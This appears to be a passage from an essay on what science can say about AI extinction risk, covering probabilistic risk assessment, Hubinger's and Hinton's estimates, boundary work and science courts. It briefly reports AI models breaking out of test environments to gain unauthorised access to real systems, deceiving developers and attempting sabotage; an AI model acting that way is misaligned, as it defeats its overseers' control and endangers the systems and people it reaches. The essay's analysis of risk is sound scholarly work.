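In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an outside commentary on the release, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk remains low. He calls such ratings "ultimately a function of vibes", because staff gather a lot of data and then judge whether it crosses a threshold, but he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. The rating is best understood as an informed expert judgement that applies only to Anthropic's existing models, not as an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

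### Adapting reactor methods to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues have tried to make this kind of judgement more systematic by adapting probabilistic risk assessment. Unlike a reactor, an AI system can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways that no diagram includes. They compare it to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

Their method starts from a list of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could harm. For each item, assessors invent scenarios that lead step by step to some damage, and work backwards from possible disasters as well. They then estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. A simple scenario might have three steps:

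P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

The estimates are ranges. Likelihood has nine levels, from more than 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and severity has six. A table assigns each combination an overall risk level from 0 to 9.

Experiments can provide inputs for the technical steps. If testers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, for example, assessors can use that as partial evidence of how likely someone is to bypass the safeguards. They still have to judge how the test compares with real use. Someone who can try ten times, with an independent 30 per cent chance each time, has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

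Assessors rely mostly on expert judgement to estimate how a technical failure could lead to a social disaster, including how far harm would spread, how institutions would respond and, for anything unprecedented, how severe the result would be. They can use past events and models as guides. Wisakanto and colleagues defend rough estimates as "a mediocre answer to the right question", but accept that the results are still subjective, hard to check and not perfectly reproducible.

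The ranges also widen when assessors multiply them. Suppose one step has a probability of between 10 and 100 per cent, and two others each have a probability of between 1 and 10 per cent. The result could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a thousandfold range from inputs that were each uncertain by a factor of ten.

This method's overall score is the highest risk level among the scenarios, whereas reactor analysts add up the probabilities of the different routes to a meltdown. Using the highest level keeps the worst danger visible but can understate the total risk. For example, ten independent scenarios with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each have a combined probability of about 1 in 100. The method could also exaggerate the risk, because it keeps the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons.

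The method is easier to defend as a way to organise an argument. It makes assessors write down their evidence and assumptions, so critics can see which step an estimate depends on and testers can see which measurement would help most. Rasmussen's reactor safety study had a similar strength, though his team had real failure rates for many of the reactor's parts.

### Whether testing can reach the decisive links

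There is a good case that testing is steadily moving parts of the question of AI catastrophe into science. Researchers now measure how long a jailbreak takes to find, how much reasoning a model can do unseen and how often awareness of being tested affects its choices. Anthropic raised its risk rating when the evidence got worse, as one would expect of an empirical claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a subject for research, which implies an expectation of progress.

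Frequent releases also let researchers test whether results carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones. They can use one generation of models to predict how the next will behave, publish the prediction and check it. The argument about superintelligent AI now lacks a tested theory, and a long record of successful predictions would begin to provide one.

The opposing view is that the most important links concern systems nobody has built. Present models can't overpower humanity, so tests of them can't directly show what a model would do if it could, or whether safeguards would hold. On this view, researchers could measure present systems perfectly and still know little about the probability of extinction.

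Even a good record of predictions would leave considerable doubt. If safety results carried over through ten generations of AI systems in a row, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure in the next would still be about 26 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the chance of failure is the same in every generation, but the first system able to escape human control would have a dangerous ability that its predecessors lacked.

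Tests can therefore more easily give strong reasons to raise an estimate of the danger than to bring it close to zero. If stronger models kept acting against their developers' wishes and safeguards kept failing to stop them, that would be direct evidence about several links in the chain. Good results would justify a very low estimate only if combined with the tested theory that is still missing.

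## What scientists may claim about AI catastrophe

Scientists can say a good deal about what today's AI systems do and much less about whether AI will kill everyone, but the public often wants to hear about both at once. Weinberg gave scientists two duties in such debates. They should make clear where science ends, which he called crucially important, and they should use what they know about related questions to bring "discipline and order" to the argument about those that science can't answer.

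In ordinary science, scientists judge whether their peers are competent to recognise the truth. On questions science cannot answer, experts can offer only opinions, and Weinberg thought their credibility, meaning whether they tell the whole truth as they see it, mattered at least as much as their competence. He still expected scientists on opposing sides to follow the rules of scientific argument. The journalist Robert Bartley had asked what they would otherwise "have to offer that the next man does not".

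### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's number

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

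Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was narrower than many summaries of it. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake, and he thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it act as its developers intend) and was not clearly on track to have one.

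By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Axios attributed the alarm to insiders and outsiders interpreting such numbers differently. Inside an AI company, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outsiders compare it to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

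Weinberg noticed that an unlikely reactor accident seems to become more plausible once the public starts discussing it. September 2026 was somewhat different, because Hubinger had not described a remote possibility. People who were frightened by "more than 10 per cent" had understood the number correctly, but they couldn't tell from it how little evidence supported it over a much lower or higher one.

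The details also changed as people repeated them. The Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (凤凰网, 2026) attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has often given a figure of 10 to 20 per cent. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, while *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse.

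### Hinton's "wild guess"

Hinton had told CNN in August that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and giving a gut feeling, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. He set a good example of Weinberg's first duty by saying where the science ended and including his own number among the guesses.

Hinton was less careful on the BBC the day after Coxon's post. According to 凤凰网, he said that 10 per cent did not seem an unreasonable estimate, that nobody knew how to estimate the risk properly, and that it would be silly to say 1 per cent. But if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see what rules out 1 per cent. His reason was that humanity has never dealt with a technology that might soon be smarter than people. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is very confident of survival, but not to prefer 10 per cent to 1 per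 cent, since ignorance alone doesn't make a moderate number right, as the guess about Yellowstone showed.

### Five kinds of statement

The claims people made that month had different kinds of support. Some were measured results, which report what someone observed under stated conditions. For example, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Investigators can check such a claim against computer logs, and other researchers can try to reproduce the behaviour. A scientist can report such a result with full authority, but only for those systems and conditions.

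Coxon also wrote that progress "is not slowing" and that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything". The prediction is an extrapolation, so it depends on both past data and the assumption that whatever produced the trend will continue. Scientists can speak with authority about the data, but they have less authority about the prediction the further ahead it looks. For example, in AISI's tests of unwritten reasoning, GPT-6 Astra raised the record from six-minute problems to 40-minute ones. Another proportional jump of that size would bring the record to about four and a half hours, but a single jump is very little evidence that there will be another.

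A probability can also be conditional on a stated model. For example, under the linear no-threshold model, exposing a million people to 1 milligray of radiation each would cause roughly 100 extra deaths. A scientist can defend that estimate without knowing whether the model holds at such low doses, because anyone can repeat the calculation. The scientist's authority is therefore limited to what follows from the model and doesn't extend to whether the model is right.

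A claim can be conditional without a model to support it. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence before alignment improves, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", as Axios reports. This is clearer than an overall p(doom) because it separates the danger of building such a system from the chance that anyone will. But Christiano gave no model in that sentence from which a reader could calculate the result, and "I expect" accurately marks it as a personal judgement.

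Hubinger's figure is a personal probability, and he correctly labelled it as one with the word "personally". It shows what a well-placed researcher believes, but his job title makes it sound like a professional finding. Gold, a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that journalists and other non-specialists take the number for an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting AI extinction. Gold is right about how people hear the number, but if researchers stopped giving numbers, as he proposes, they would also hide their beliefs from people who have good reason to want to know them.

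Recommendations combine beliefs about facts with values. Coxon wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei had just published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting training or technical progress. According to paddo, this shows that they disagreed about who should be in charge rather than about the danger. They may also have disagreed about what competitors would do if one company stopped. Predictions like this, about particular people, are among the hardest for science to make.

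Scientists have no special authority over the values in a recommendation, but the evidence behind it can be strong. Constantin reports that in October 2026, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for a global organisation that would decide how securely companies must contain models capable of hacking and would keep a record of failures. Containment had already failed several times, so their proposal didn't depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction.

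### Hubinger's figure rewritten

Hubinger's caveats were easy to miss in news coverage. 钛媒体's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* reports that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence that might emerge if AI repeatedly improved itself. Maxwell (2026) includes these caveats in the article but not in its headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

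A researcher with a similar view could write the statement below. The two component probabilities and the judgement at the end are invented.

> AI models have broken into real computer systems during tests, but I think the danger from present models is low. I am worried that AI will begin to improve itself and become superintelligent. I put the chance of that within ten years at 40 per cent, judging partly from recent progress. My company has no plan that is clearly on track to make such a system safe. If somebody builds one anyway, I guess there is a 30 per cent chance it will kill everyone, which makes the overall chance 12 per cent. No data or tested theory supports the 30 per cent, and other well-informed people would say less than 1 per cent or more than 90. I would slow AI down even for a risk of 1 per cent, because avoiding extinction matters more to me than getting the benefits of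 AI a few years earlier.

Readers can now disagree with one part at a time. Someone who changes the 30 per cent to 1 per cent and accepts everything else gets an overall risk of 0.4 per cent. Someone else might accept the overall risk of 12 per cent and still oppose slowing down, for example because they think it would only give the lead to a more reckless company.

All this is too long for a headline, and many readers would skip to the 12 per cent. But even in a short post, a scientist has room to write "this is my guess, and no data can confirm it".

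### A warning without a number

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. TechRadar notes that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

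The sentence is a recommendation, but it also implies a factual claim, that the risk is large enough to belong on the same list as nuclear war. Because it gives no number, someone who thought the probability was 1 per cent and someone who thought it was 50 per cent could both sign it. Leaving out a number was sensible for a group with no shared estimate, and it avoided suggesting a precision that nobody had. But it also meant that readers couldn't tell how much the signatories disagreed, and that no later event could show they had been wrong.

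The same vagueness is less useful coming from one person. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". A reader could take "meaningful" to mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent, and "very near" to mean months or years. If Christiano had a number in mind, readers would have learned more from that number, labelled as a guess.

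### Denials are estimates too

Huang became the best-known critic of the September warnings. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that Hinton's 10 per cent estimate was "not grounded on science", and that a prediction does not become scientific just because a scientist makes it. He was right on both points, and Hinton had already conceded the first.

But Huang also makes predictions. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him about AI displacing humans as the dominant species, he said it was "not going to happen" and then that it was "extremely unlikely", according to Wccftech. The first claim is stronger than the second, but if nobody can calculate the probability of extinction, there is no calculation to show that it is negligible, so neither claim has more scientific support than Hinton's.

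LeCun's position has the same weakness. Axios reports that he calls any estimate a wild guess but also says that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", for which nobody has a reliable probability either. His argument, according to The Singju Post's transcript of an interview with Hinton, is that people will stay in control because they will build AI systems to be obedient. Nobody yet knows whether present methods can make a superintelligent system obedient, so LeCun's confidence that people will manage it is a personal probability, as Hubinger's is.

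Huang also said that the pessimists' track record was "literally horrible". Hinton replied that people had dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". Both were citing a record on other questions, which is weak evidence about extinction.

A yes-or-no question can make a denial sound firmer than it is. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). Two people who both put the probability at 0.5 per cent could give opposite answers if they disagree about how high it must be to count as a risk.

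### Price's "big bang, low bar"

In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already does harm. It contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. The philosopher Huw Price thought this was close to reckless.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can get, so anyone who ignores the risk has to be extremely sure that it is small. Leading AI scientists disagreed about the danger, and Price thought that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that sure. He took no position on how large the danger is.

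Price compares the case to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. A NASA official told them he was "appalled" by their advice to delay the launch, and their own managers then overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman thought the actual risk was about 1 in 100.

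The comparison supports Price's point about listening to experts whose warnings are unwelcome. As he partly acknowledges, it is weaker evidence that the AI experts are right, because the shuttle engineers were describing a part they had designed, and nobody has yet designed a superintelligent AI.

Price also proposes a rough limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. Airlines have about three serious accidents a year with 100,000 flights a day, or about one accident per 10 million flights, and he argues that the risk from AI should be no higher. But he doesn't say what the equivalent of a flight is for AI. A risk of 1 in 10 million per year would be very different from the same risk for each new model or each conversation.

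One objection is that the principle would let anyone stop anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomical reward in return for money. Even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing it over. Price replies that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply is only as strong as those probabilities, which are mostly personal estimates. Price also says that any practical answer must depend on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which at least rules out claims like the mugger's.

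Critics of AI regulation put the burden of proof on whoever proposes to restrict other people. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this argument in their essay on extinction probabilities, saying that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Price's own discussion of criminal courts gives this view some support. Courts place the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person does so much harm, and needlessly banning a useful technology would do harm too.

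### Inductive risk

Both sides of this dispute decide how much evidence is enough by considering how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers of science call the underlying problem inductive risk, which Richard Rudner explained in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

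Richard Jeffrey answered in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. Scientists often can't know how people will use a result. For example, the same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a doctor and a vet could reasonably demand different levels of certainty.

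Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 70 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 70 per cent is the right number, and accepting it can also be a mistake.

Heather Douglas gave the argument a more practical form. Price quotes her example of emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Douglas thinks that scientists should consider the consequences of their errors, as everyone else has to, and that they choose which errors to risk long before they report a result. An AI tester, for example, may have to decide whether an ambiguous action was attempted sabotage or clumsiness. If the tester counts every doubtful case as sabotage, the measured rate goes up, and any probability reported afterwards depends on that choice.

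Gregor Betz defended the older ideal of value-free science in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, for example by giving a wide range or saying only that they can't rule something out. In his view, such claims are as safe as the everyday facts everyone relies on, so scientists can make them without judging how bad it would be to be wrong.

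Hedging works well for a claim such as "some models have attacked real systems in tests". It helps less with extinction, because the only claims that are beyond doubt are not very informative. Scientists also have to choose which of these claims to put first. "Nobody can rule out that AI will kill everyone" and "nobody has shown that AI is likely to kill everyone" are both true, but they leave readers with opposite impressions.

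### When one error is extinction and the other is delay

Some arithmetic shows how far the size of the stakes can settle the matter. Suppose a safety measure costs D and removes a share r of the extinction risk. If p is the probability of extinction without the measure and L is the loss from extinction, the measure is worth its cost when p × r × L is greater than D, or:

p > D / (r × L)

Count only the 8 billion people now alive, and measure the cost in lives too. A long pause in AI development might delay medicines that would have saved 50 million people. Compulsory safety tests might cause a much shorter delay and cost 100,000 lives. These figures are invented, but they give the following thresholds:

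| Measure | Share of the risk removed | Worth its cost if extinction is more probable than |
|---|---|---|
| Long pause | One half | 1.25% |
| Long pause | One tenth | 6.25% |
| Compulsory tests | One half | 1 in 40,000 |
| Compulsory tests | One tenth | 1 in 8,000 |

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Both groups should therefore support the tests. They would disagree about a pause that halved the risk, and both should reject one that removed only a tenth of it. So Price's low bar is convincing for cheap measures, but the critics are right to ask for better evidence for expensive ones.

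The thresholds also depend on values. Counting future generations would lower them enormously. They should be higher for anyone who thinks that advanced AI would prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics, because delaying it would then do more harm.

Hinton's best-known analogy hides this dependence. After Huang's criticism, Hinton told the Guardian that he was not making a specific prediction but pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The analogy is persuasive partly because waiting for the next bus is only a minor inconvenience. A passenger who was bleeding to death and had no other way to reach a hospital might get on.

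The arithmetic also shows why scientists should not build caution into the probabilities they report. Suppose a scientist believes that the risk is 1 per cent but reports 5 per cent because underestimating it would be so terrible. An official whose threshold of 1.25 per cent already allows for how terrible extinction would be then approves the long pause, which the official would have rejected at 1 per cent. The scientist and the official have together counted the badness of extinction twice. Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore the better rule for reporting probabilities, even though Douglas is right that scientists can't keep values out of all the work behind the numbers. Scientists can at least say which way they leaned in doubtful cases.

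### Reporting likelihood and confidence separately

The IPCC has a format for reporting uncertain findings. It rates how much evidence there is for a finding and how far experts agree, and combines the two into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". It reports likelihood on a separate scale, where "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent and "unlikely" means at most 33 per cent. By default, a likelihood term implies high confidence in the finding.

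In this format, Hubinger's statement would be "more than 10 per cent, with very low confidence, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree". An IPCC author would probably give no likelihood on that basis. That standard may be too strict for AI, since people who have to decide soon will make up a number if nobody gives them one.

Two people who give the same probability should accept the same bet, but the less confident one should change her estimate more when new evidence arrives. Suppose both give a 10 per cent chance that the next ball drawn from an urn will be black, and each ball is put back before the next draw. One has counted the balls and knows that a tenth are black. The other has a hunch, to which she gives as much weight as ten earlier draws that produced one black ball. After ten more draws without a black ball, the first person still says 10 per cent and the second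 says 5 per cent (1 in 20). Low confidence is therefore a reason to pay for research and to prefer reversible measures.

Using one word for both likelihood and confidence can mislead readers. When Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low" and cited increased uncertainty, readers could not tell how much of the change came from greater danger and how much from lower confidence in the estimate. With separate ratings for likelihood and confidence, they could have distinguished the two.

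### Evidence that outsiders can't inspect

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. An insider is well placed to observe this, and two other Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate". His account is evidence about what people at these companies believe, but it is evidence about extinction only if those beliefs depend on something that outsiders haven't seen.

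Employees of AI companies may well know things that outsiders don't, because they can use models before release and read internal results. But Coxon worked on pretraining rather than safety, and paddo reports that he had joined Anthropic only in July. His colleagues' agreement is also weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. They see the same internal evidence and talk to each other, and a company that describes itself as safety-minded tends to attract people who already worry about AI.

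Outsiders can ask an insider which of the five kinds of statement they are hearing. An evaluator with access could confirm the claim "I have seen a model do this" without publishing secrets. An anonymous survey of staff could test the claim "Everyone here is frightened." If an insider offers only a probability and says the reasons are confidential, outsiders can't examine the reasoning and should treat the number as one more personal estimate. Similarly, the physicists who calculated that a bomb would not ignite the air seem to have been right, but outsiders had to take their word for it for more than thirty years, until the report became public in 1979.

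### Money on both sides

Hubinger posted his figure weeks before Anthropic's public share offering, which Axios said could value the company at $2 trillion. Some people took the post for marketing, reasoning that a product that might destroy the world must be powerful. Coxon denied that the fears he described were a "marketing stunt". By November, Kennedy (2026) was joking in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Anthropic's new investors could not say Amodei hadn't warned them.

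Huang's company sells the chips that other companies use to train AI, so it would lose sales if governments slowed AI development. He has accused the other side of using fear to create business for cybersecurity firms. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the business professor Erik Gordon says that Huang is "talking his own book", or promoting his own investments, but thinks his optimism is genuine.

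Such motives are a poor guide to who is right, partly because they can explain almost any statement. If Anthropic had called its technology perfectly safe, critics would have said that it was protecting its share price. Sanders responded to the September warnings by promising a bill to pause the industry, although the *Nature* editorial had argued that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

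A speaker's interests matter most when listeners have to take a claim on trust. If a company publishes a test that others can repeat, it makes little difference who paid for it. Nobody can check a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe that way, so listeners need to know what the speaker stands to gain. The Conversation handled this well by disclosing the interests of its five experts, one of whom had worked on a project with OpenAI funding.

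It also helps to notice when people say something against their own interests. According to paddo, Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. Hubinger's number might conceivably have impressed investors, but his admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was much less likely to, which makes it the more credible part of his post.

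## Who draws the line around science and who decides beyond it

When scientists can't answer a question, somebody else has to decide what to do about it. Anyone who says where science ends therefore also says who should decide. The main criticism of Weinberg's concept is that people with a stake in the decision have reason to draw that line where it suits them. Jasanoff (1987) developed this criticism in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, using American disputes over chemicals that cause cancer. Scientists, officials and interest groups all drew the line between science and policy in ways that furthered their own interests, and "trans-science" was one of the terms they argued over.

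### Boundary work

Boundary work is sociologists' term for drawing the line between science and non-science in a way that gives or denies someone authority. According to STS Infrastructures, a website on the social study of science, Thomas Gieryn first used the idea to explain how scientists protect their field from threats such as fraud and pseudo-science. Jasanoff and others then applied it to the scientists who advise governments.

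In the 1970s, American agencies had to control cancer-causing chemicals before anyone came to harm, so they relied on assumptions that nobody could test directly. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005) lists several: no dose is safe, harm is proportional to dose, and people are as sensitive as the most sensitive test animals. The chemical industry called these assumptions scientifically untenable and wanted impartial experts outside the agencies to review them. The industry treated the assumptions as scientific claims for independent scientists to judge, while the agencies treated them as cautious policies, to be decided by the agencies that Congress had put in charge.

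Agencies also moved the line when their own advisers disagreed with them. In the late 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a limit on ozone in the air, and its official scientific advisers found fault with the evidence. Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, recounts that the EPA then consulted a more sympathetic panel and argued that some questions, such as what counts as an "adverse health effect", were matters of policy that the official advisers had no right to review. The EPA had a point, since whether an hour of coughing is an adverse effect depends partly on values, but it made the argument only after the advisers had objected.

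### The science charade

Officials can also move the line the other way and present a policy choice as a scientific finding, which the law professor Wendy Wagner named the science charade. Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, argues that agencies "exaggerate the contributions made by science" when they set limits on toxic chemicals, to avoid accountability for the underlying policy decisions.

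Her example is an agency that wants to know how much formaldehyde in drinking water would give one person in a million cancer. It has to take several steps:

1. Decide whether to count all the tumours in test animals or only the malignant ones.
2. Measure how many tumours high doses cause in those animals.
3. Choose a curve that extends the result to low doses.
4. Decide how much more sensitive people may be than the animals.

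Only the second step is an experiment. For the third, biologists can say which curves are plausible but not which is right. For the same amount of the sweetener saccharin, one curve implied one death per billion people and another implied 1,200 cancers per million, a roughly millionfold difference. If the agency publishes only the final concentration, that number looks like a laboratory result.

Wagner thinks the charade is rational for agencies under the existing rules, because citizens, judges and elected officials find it hard to challenge a decision that sounds technical. But it causes delay, since experts go on debating science that can't settle the matter. By 1987, agencies had issued fewer than 15 per cent of the standards required by laws that made them find a safe level of each chemical. Where Congress had them require the best available technology instead, they issued on average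 three times as many standards in the same time.

Opponents of regulation can use the same analysis. *Science Badly Used*, a speech published by the Cato Institute, called the EPA's risk assessments trans-science because they deal with cancer risks thousands of times too small for epidemiologists to detect. That is accurate, but an undetectable risk can still be real. *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad, 2003), by a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, ranked Wagner's article among the most significant of the previous decade on environmental regulation. Companies benefit from the argument that regulators' numbers are partly policy, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

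### A contested line can still mark a real difference

Jasanoff concludes that people settle the boundary between science and policy by negotiation and convention rather than finding it ready-made. This is convincing as an account of how people place the line, but it doesn't follow that the evidence is equally good on both sides. Researchers can detect extra cancer deaths among nuclear workers in the range from 0 to 50 milligrays, but not at 1.5 milligrays. An agency and a power company may argue about where between those doses the science runs out, but their argument doesn't change what researchers can detect.

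Weinberg had interests too, as the director of a nuclear laboratory. But a campaigner against nuclear power who repeated his calculation would also find that the experiment required eight billion mice. The best reply to someone who calls a question unscientific is therefore to ask what study would settle it and whether anyone could carry it out, since the answer doesn't depend on who benefits.

Even critics of the line between science and policy want to keep some version of it. Wagner proposes that the law require agencies to separate science from policy in their decisions and that courts check the separation. Jasanoff rejects a rigid separation of facts from values but advises governments to keep the roles of scientists and policymakers institutionally separate, because an agency needs outside scientists to vouch for its evidence.

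### Both moves in the AI debate

Some people call the danger from AI unscientific in order to dismiss it. Jensen Huang did this with Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent, although his own confident denial had no better support.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contains a more careful example. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the "self-styled AI safety community" with a broader scientific community that relies on practices such as peer review, and say that nobody owes the safety community deference. They add that a view isn't wrong just because it is unorthodox. Refusing deference is reasonable for a probability that nobody can check, but less reasonable for an experiment in which a model deceives its developers, because other researchers can repeat the experiment whichever community it came from.

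Others present guesses as expert knowledge. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released an opinion poll and a statement against building superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". The poll had found that 5 per cent of Americans supported the existing, unregulated development of AI. The other 95 per cent could include people who wanted light regulation or had no opinion. Many experts do want a ban, but his claim about experts leaves out those who don't.

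A job title can have a similar effect. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer, but the company's name makes his personal judgement sound better supported than it is.

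In Wagner's charade, agencies used numbers to hide a decision they had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a different one, in which experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and officials turn the numbers back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent, a number that hardly seems to have conveyed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve "techno-optimist" for people whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

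### Politics and hearings

Weinberg wanted scientists to first answer every question they could, and he described two institutions for dealing with the rest. One was ordinary politics, in which voters, politicians and pressure groups bargain until they produce a law or a budget. He thought politics was the right way to settle disagreements about values, such as whether faster air travel was worth its cost. But winning a vote doesn't make a factual claim true, and campaigners exaggerate.

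The other was the adversary hearing, which he thought the best alternative for factual questions that science can't answer. Before anyone could build a nuclear reactor in the United States, a licensing board heard the company that wanted to build it and any opponents who intervened. Each side could question the other's witnesses. The board could grant a licence only if it found "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not endanger the public.

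Scientists tend to dislike such hearings because lawyers are poor judges of scientific competence. Weinberg replied that cross-examination is good at testing credibility. A lawyer can ask a witness in front of the board whether any experiment supports his number, and the witness may have to admit that none does. Neither Gofman and Tamplin nor their critics had volunteered such an admission in their argument over low doses of radiation.

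Hearings work badly if one side knows much more than the other. The lawyer Harold Green argued that the public's representatives usually knew less than the company, and that the Atomic Energy Commission's staff sided with the company against them. Weinberg replied that the staff examined every application so thoroughly that companies complained about the delay. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because staff who have spent months improving a design may well end up defending it.

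Hearings can also force a decision too early. During the dispute about emergency cooling, people used licensing hearings to announce the result of an unfinished scientific argument, and Weinberg feared that political pressure would settle it before the experiments did. Wagner (2005) objects more broadly, in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, that interest groups who review science as adversaries pick it apart without improving it, and that the officials in charge sometimes lack the scientific competence to tell a serious criticism from a tactical one.

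The losers may not accept the result either. In the 1970s, Minnesota farmers fought a high-voltage power line they feared would harm people's health. A state council held public hearings, rejected the health claims and approved the line, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset* (2020) reports that protesters then blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and that gunshots injured a guard.

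### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought scientists could hold better hearings than lawyers. In 1967 he proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later named the science court. A presidential task force took up the idea in 1976. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no part in the dispute. Experts on each side would present their evidence and cross-examine each other, and the judges would then report on the facts. Banks (1980) explains in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* that the report would have no legal force, and politicians would still decide what to do.

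*The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) is a first-hand account by Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had proposed something similar and served on the task force. About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic, ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had also endorsed one. Within days Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and his administration had other priorities. The name hadn't helped, because it reminded people of the authorities who told Galileo that the Sun went round the Earth.

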